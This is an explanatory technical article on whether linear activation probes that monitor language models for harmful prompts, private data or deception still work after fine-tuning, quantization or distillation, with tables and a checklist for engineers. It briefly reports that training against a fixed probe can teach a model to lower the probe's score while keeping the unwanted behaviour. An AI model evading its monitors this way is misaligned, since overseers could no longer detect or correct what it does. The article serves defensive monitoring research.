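Each premise can be false even if every premise above it is true, and the premises need different tests. A newly trained probe tests the first, and the old probe's AUC tests the second. AUC can't test the third, because it doesn't depend on the threshold, and it can't test the fourth if the test prompts share the training prompts' biases.

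### When the model stays the same

Rotation with depth doesn't affect a probe that was trained on layer 17 and still reads it, provided the model's weights haven't changed. The same prompt gives the same layer 17 activation, and so the same score, however much the harm direction rotates by layer 25. The rotation matters only if the probe reads another layer.

New kinds of input are a bigger risk. Tsatsos trained harm probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The table compares the probes' AUC after a change of prompts with their AUC after a change of model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1.

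| Base model | XSTest, base model | XSTest, distilled model | OR-Bench, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.840 |

The Llama probe's AUC fell by 0.24 when the prompts changed from XSTest to OR-Bench, but by only 0.01 when the model changed. Some of the larger drop may be because OR-Bench is harder to classify, not because the probe failed to transfer. But the threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts also failed on OR-Bench, where it caught only 19–34% of the toxic ones.

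In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied another change of context, input length, and found that existing probes performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. They introduced a family of probes called MultiMax, which classify long inputs more accurately than probes that average over tokens. Their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against the misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks.

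Averaging token scores can miss a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token in the passage scores 3, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. If the passage has 100 tokens, the average is 1 in a 200-token prompt, which raises the alarm, but −0.96 in a 10,000-token prompt, which doesn't. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but benign prompts then score higher as they get longer, because they have more chances for a stray high score. If benign token scores vary independently and normally around −1 with standard deviation 1, the highest of 200 will be about 1.7 on average, and the highest of 10,000 about 2.9. So a threshold chosen on short prompts will be wrong for long ones under either rule, even though the direction hasn't changed.

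Kramár and colleagues also recommend a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute passes some inputs on to a language model. Language models work better on unfamiliar inputs but need too much compute to run on everything.

Reading more layers can help when the engineer doesn't know where the information will be. Meyoyan and Del Corro, in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train small classifiers that draw on all tokens and layers instead of one token or layer fixed in advance. The classifiers reuse activations the model has already computed, so they add little computation. But reading more layers doesn't protect against every change of context. During a conversation about chakras, the factuality direction reversed at every layer where factuality was decodable.

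### What routine updates do to a frozen probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the second premise on a large scale. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at six layers each, always reading the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. There were four monitors:

- *Harmfulness* detects harmful prompts.
- *Privacy* detects text that contains personal information.
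- *High-stakes* distinguishes synthetic prompts about high-stakes situations from low-stakes versions on the same topics.
- *Refusal* uses XSTest. Despite its name, its labels describe whether the prompt is safe, not whether the model refuses.

Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model and ran the frozen probes on the results. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Merged LoRA then adds these matrices to the weights, and QLoRA quantizes the original weights before training. The fine-tuning data covered general instruction following, safe refusal or the removal of personal information.

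This gave 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
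| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The cells aren't independent, because each of the 84 combinations of model, monitor and update was measured at six layers with five probes that share most of their training data. Ordinary and merged LoRA are also nearly the same test, since they produce almost equivalent weights, and the same cells failed under both. But the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is far too large to be noise, and it appeared in both models.

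Results varied almost as much across monitors as across updates. The next table combines the results for all the updates. Its fourth column gives the change in the share of positive examples each monitor catches when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| Monitor | Original AUC | Median change in AUC | Median change in share caught | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
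| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher, at 82–86% for privacy and 8–12% for refusal. Some of the damage to the privacy monitor may come from the choice of updates, because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning directly trained the models to handle personal information differently. Duan also suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, may lie along directions in which activations vary little and which fine-tuning can easily shift.

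A small fall in AUC can accompany a much larger fall in the share of cases a monitor catches. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of target cases it caught fell by 12 percentage points. The earlier example of a rotated harm direction is similar. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the original probe catches 75% of harmful requests. After a 30° rotation, it catches only 61%, although its AUC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967.

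### Why Tsatsos found so little loss

Tsatsos's results look much better. Despite the rotations of 17° to 35° mentioned earlier, the AUC of the transferred probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. Distillation on 800,000 examples is also a much heavier intervention than a small LoRA run.

The comparison slightly overstates how well the old probes transferred. In all eight successors, a new probe trained on the successor did better than the old probe had done on the base model, so the classes had become easier to separate. On the successors, the old probes did worse than the new ones by 0.006 to 0.033. They lost some performance to the update, but the easier separation made up for most of it.

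The task explains some of the remaining difference from Duan's results. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which was also the basis of Duan's most stable monitor. If Duan had tested only that monitor, the two studies would seem to agree fairly well.

But XSTest probes can get worse after fine-tuning too. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained them on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The frozen probes' AUC fell by an average of 0.048 to 0.098. A few hundred examples therefore hurt the probes more than DeepSeek's 800,000 did, so the amount of training can't be the most important factor.

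The content of the training may matter more. Refusal examples change how a model treats unsafe requests, which is close to what a harm probe measures. Duan's harmfulness monitor likewise degraded mainly under safety-related fine-tuning and lost only 0.017 under privacy training. But Duan's safety training left the XSTest monitor comparatively stable, which is hard to reconcile with Bakker and Louizos's result.

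The choice of token could also matter. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, with no chat template. Duan read the final token of the template, where the model is about to begin its answer. Laubrock found that base-model probes for authorship transferred well at the tokens of the text but less well at the last token of the prompt. Reading the last token before the answer therefore seems riskier than reading the tokens of the request, though Laubrock's evidence is from a different task.

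Tsatsos chose the layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to separate. Duan and Bakker and Louizos used fixed sets of layers, starting at layer 4. Weak probes on early layers could account for some of their losses, although Duan found that fine-tuning degraded probes on most layers.

Nobody has changed these factors one at a time. Researchers could do so with fairly little effort, for example by averaging over the last eight request tokens in Duan's fine-tuned models and reading the final template token in Tsatsos's successors. Until someone does, the engineer can't tell from a description of an update whether her probe will still work afterward.

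She can't tell by measuring the rotation either. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC. If rotation were the only change and both classes formed round clouds, the probes should have kept 82–86% of the class separation in the distilled models. They kept 88–98%, perhaps because part of the harm direction's turn was at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect the probe's scores.

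### Is the information still there?

When a frozen probe fails on an updated model, training a new probe on that model shows whether the information is still there. Duan did this for 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so in these cases fine-tuning had moved the information without removing it.

Retraining a probe doesn't always restore its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while new probes trained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. The model may have lost some of the information, or it may have encoded it in a way that a linear probe reads less well. This result complicates Tsatsos's preliminary finding that reinforcement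 learning barely changes activations, and the effect must depend on the particular run.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives a clearer case of fading. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M with linear classifiers attached, which trained the model to make certain words in the recent text easy to decode. New probes could then detect these words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto removed the classifiers and trained the model on ordinary text. The AUC of new probes fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000 steps, close to that of a model without the extra training.

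This information was there only because Dingeto had trained the model to keep it. Training probably does more to preserve information about whether a request is harmful, because that affects the model's answer. Still, the experiment suggests that a property can fade quickly if nothing in training rewards the model for representing it linearly.

### Translating the new activations back

If the information has only moved, the engineer can repair the probe without new labels. She runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$ that turn the new activations into the old ones:

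$$\min_{A,\,c}\ \sum_x \lVert A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) + c - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

She can then apply the old probe to the translated activations. Multiplying out the score gives

$$w\cdot(A\,h_{\text{new}} + c) + b = (A^\top w)\cdot h_{\text{new}} + (w\cdot c + b),$$

so the repaired monitor is just a linear probe with new weights and a new offset, and it costs no more to run. The labels aren't needed because the map is fitted to reproduce the old activations, not to predict harm. For the same reason, a perfect translation would also reproduce all of the old probe's mistakes.

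Duan tried this on 216 cells and counted all 111 that needed repair as repaired. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. But the scores were good. The privacy monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and translation brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Performance got much worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

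Dingeto got a similar result in small models. Frozen probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and probes didn't transfer at all between models trained from different random seeds. An affine map like the one above, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored full performance in all nine cases.

Dingeto also tried simpler maps. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it required a more general change along 16 to 64 dimensions, and changing only one or four dimensions recovered almost none. These figures come from three pairs of models, only one of which involved continued training, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

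A rotation falls short because it preserves all lengths and angles, while training can stretch the space and tilt features towards each other. Suppose the old activation was $(a, b)$, where $a$ measures harm and $b$ measures an unrelated feature, and the old probe reads the first coordinate. After an update, the activation is $(a+b,\ b)$. The frozen probe now returns $a+b$, so the unrelated feature counts as much as harm. An affine map can subtract the second coordinate from the first and recover $a$ exactly. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best rotation turns the activations by about 27°, and the probe then returns

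$$0.89a + 0.45b.$$

The unrelated feature still has half as much weight in this score as harm. A 45° rotation would remove it from the score but would match the old activations less well overall. No rotation can restore both coordinates, because the two features are no longer at right angles.

The method needs old and new activations for the same prompts, so the engineer has to keep either the old model or a store of its activations. If she also kept her labelled prompts, retraining the probe may be simpler, because a request to build a bomb is still harmful after the update. Realignment is more useful when she can't get the original labels, or when they describe the model's own behaviour. For example, if her probe predicted whether the model's reply would be deceptive, she would need someone to label the new model's replies before she could retrain it.

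### Probes that use distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They pick several hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new input by how far its activation is from each anchor's activation. The distance to anchor $a_i$ is the angle

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right),$$

where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these lists can therefore run on a model with a different number of layers or dimensions. Rotating a model's whole residual stream leaves all the angles unchanged, as long as the anchors' activations come from the same model.

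The researchers trained probes on some models and applied them to others. For each target model, they chose the source model whose probe did best on models other than the target. The table gives the average AUC.

| Task | Probe trained on the target model | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
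| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, MMLU questions | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA questions | 0.891 | 0.731 |

When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probes performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

Transfer sometimes failed in ways the engineer could have discovered only with labelled examples from the new model. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, while a probe trained on that model worked well. The maths probe reached only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. For unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, the AUC was between 0.575 and 0.792 on three model families outside the original pool, though these estimates are noisy because the models gave few unsafe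 replies.

Anchors did better when the model was only updated. After the refusal fine-tuning, standard probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 of AUC, while anchored probes lost only 0.001 to 0.042. But the anchored probes used anchor activations from before the update, so each angle was measured between a new activation and an old one. A rotation between the two versions would change those angles, so invariance to rotation can't explain the result. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model didn't help overall.

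A more likely explanation is that these probes read six layers at once. On the 7-billion-parameter model, anchored probes that read a single layer were no better than standard probes, and often worse. The standard probes also read one layer each, so the comparison does not show whether a standard probe that read all six would have been just as robust.

A related method learns a map between two models' activations without assuming that each layer has one counterpart. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained these maps for 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The maps rebuilt each layer of one model from a band of neighbouring layers in the other. Maps restricted to a single source layer were worse at matching activations from the same prompt. The researchers also used the maps to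 move a hallucination probe between models, and this worked better than the earlier methods they tried. If the engineer's next model has 40 layers instead of 32, she shouldn't expect any single layer in it to correspond to layer 17 in the old one.

### The threshold can fail on its own

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested the third premise on 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze both, and then updated the model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

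The false alarm rate at least doubled for 10 of the 18 probes, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. For one other probe, the rate fell by at least half, which means the probe had become more permissive than its owner intended. But the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 for each of these 11 probes, and none of the 18 had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests. The two halves of the study used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so we don't know which of these caused the difference.

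A change in AUC of less than 0.006 is compatible with a fifteenfold rise in false alarms because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the benign scores. If those scores are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a 1% rate puts the threshold at $T = \mu + 2.33\sigma$. When the update changes the mean and standard deviation to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the new rate is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu'}{\sigma'}\right).$$

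Raising every benign score by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change. Increasing the spread of the benign scores by 30% without changing their mean raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim found that the mean and spread of the benign scores accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 further measurements.

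Tsatsos's data show the same effect. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones, although the AUC barely changed.

This is the easiest of the four problems to fix. The engineer can run her benign prompts through the new model and move the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. When Shire and Kim did this in their first nine tests, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the benign prompts have to resemble what users send. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study in which the same repair worked only when the benign prompts came from the population used to validate the threshold.

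Resetting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't guarantee that the probe still catches harmful requests. Realignment preserved AUC in Shire and Kim's tests, but with maps fitted by ridge regression, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every group of nine cases they examined. This may be because regression predictions vary less than the data they are fitted to, which changes the spread of the scores. So the threshold needs resetting after realignment too.

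### Does the label still describe what the probe reads?

A probe can pass every test so far and still measure the wrong thing. Tsatsos compared the harm probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, the best text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640, and the probes' margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The smallest margin was for Llama-3.1-8B, the engineer's model, so on that data her probe adds little to what she could learn about harm by counting strings of characters.

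If a probe still works after a model update, that is only weak evidence that its label is right. A probe that detects alarming words should transfer well, because every version of a model has to represent the words in its prompt. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would do a task correctly, then applied them to later stages of pretraining. One design, trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final model. The paper concludes that the link between activations and correctness is an invariant property of the architecture. But a probe that had learned to recognise difficult questions would also keep working, because some questions are hard for every checkpoint. Another design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so stability depends on the probe as well as the model.

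An update can also make a correct label wrong. If the harm probe partly detects that the model is about to refuse, it may work well until a developer trains the model to refuse medical questions or to comply with more requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe can also make it unreliable, because the model may learn to lower the probe's score while keeping the unwanted behaviour. The best test is to run the probe, at the start and again after every update, on examples that separate harm from the features that usually accompany it: alarming but safe requests, harmful requests in mild language, harmful requests that the model accepts, and safe requests that it refuses.

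### Checks after an update

Before the update, the engineer should save her labelled prompts, a large sample of ordinary benign traffic, the difficult examples just described, and the old model's activations on all of them. After the update, she can run the following checks.

1. **Count the false alarms.** Run the benign sample through the new model at the old threshold, and reset the threshold if the rate has changed. A small sample won't do. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 prompts will usually show between 0.4% and 1.6%, while a sample of 10,000 narrows this to between 0.8% and 1.2%.
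2. **Count the harmful requests caught.** Do this at the new threshold, on labelled prompts that the probe did not train on. The AUC is worth recording too, but it can look healthy when the share caught has fallen by ten points or more.
3. **Train a new probe.** Its score shows how much a linear probe could still get from that layer. If it does much better than the old one, she can simply switch to it, or realign the old one if she can't retrain.
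4. **Rerun the difficult examples.** She should compare the results with those of a text-only classifier, and include long prompts and long conversations if the monitor will see them in use.

The pattern of results suggests what has gone wrong.

| Result on the new model | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| AUC steady, false alarms up or down | threshold | reset it on benign prompts |
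| Old probe worse, new probe as good as before | direction | retrain or realign, then reset the threshold |
| Old and new probes both worse | information lost or no longer linear | other tokens or layers, or a nonlinear probe |
| Good on ordinary tests, poor on difficult examples | label | retrain with examples that separate the properties |

An organisation with hundreds of probes may not be able to run every check at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would degrade, using only information available before the update, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For kinds of update it had never seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. That is accurate enough to decide which probes to check first. Fine-tuned models should be checked before quantized ones, but quantized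 models still need a quick check. In Bakker and Louizos's smaller Qwen model, 4-bit quantization alone lowered the standard probes' AUC by an average of 0.036, with most of the loss at a single layer.
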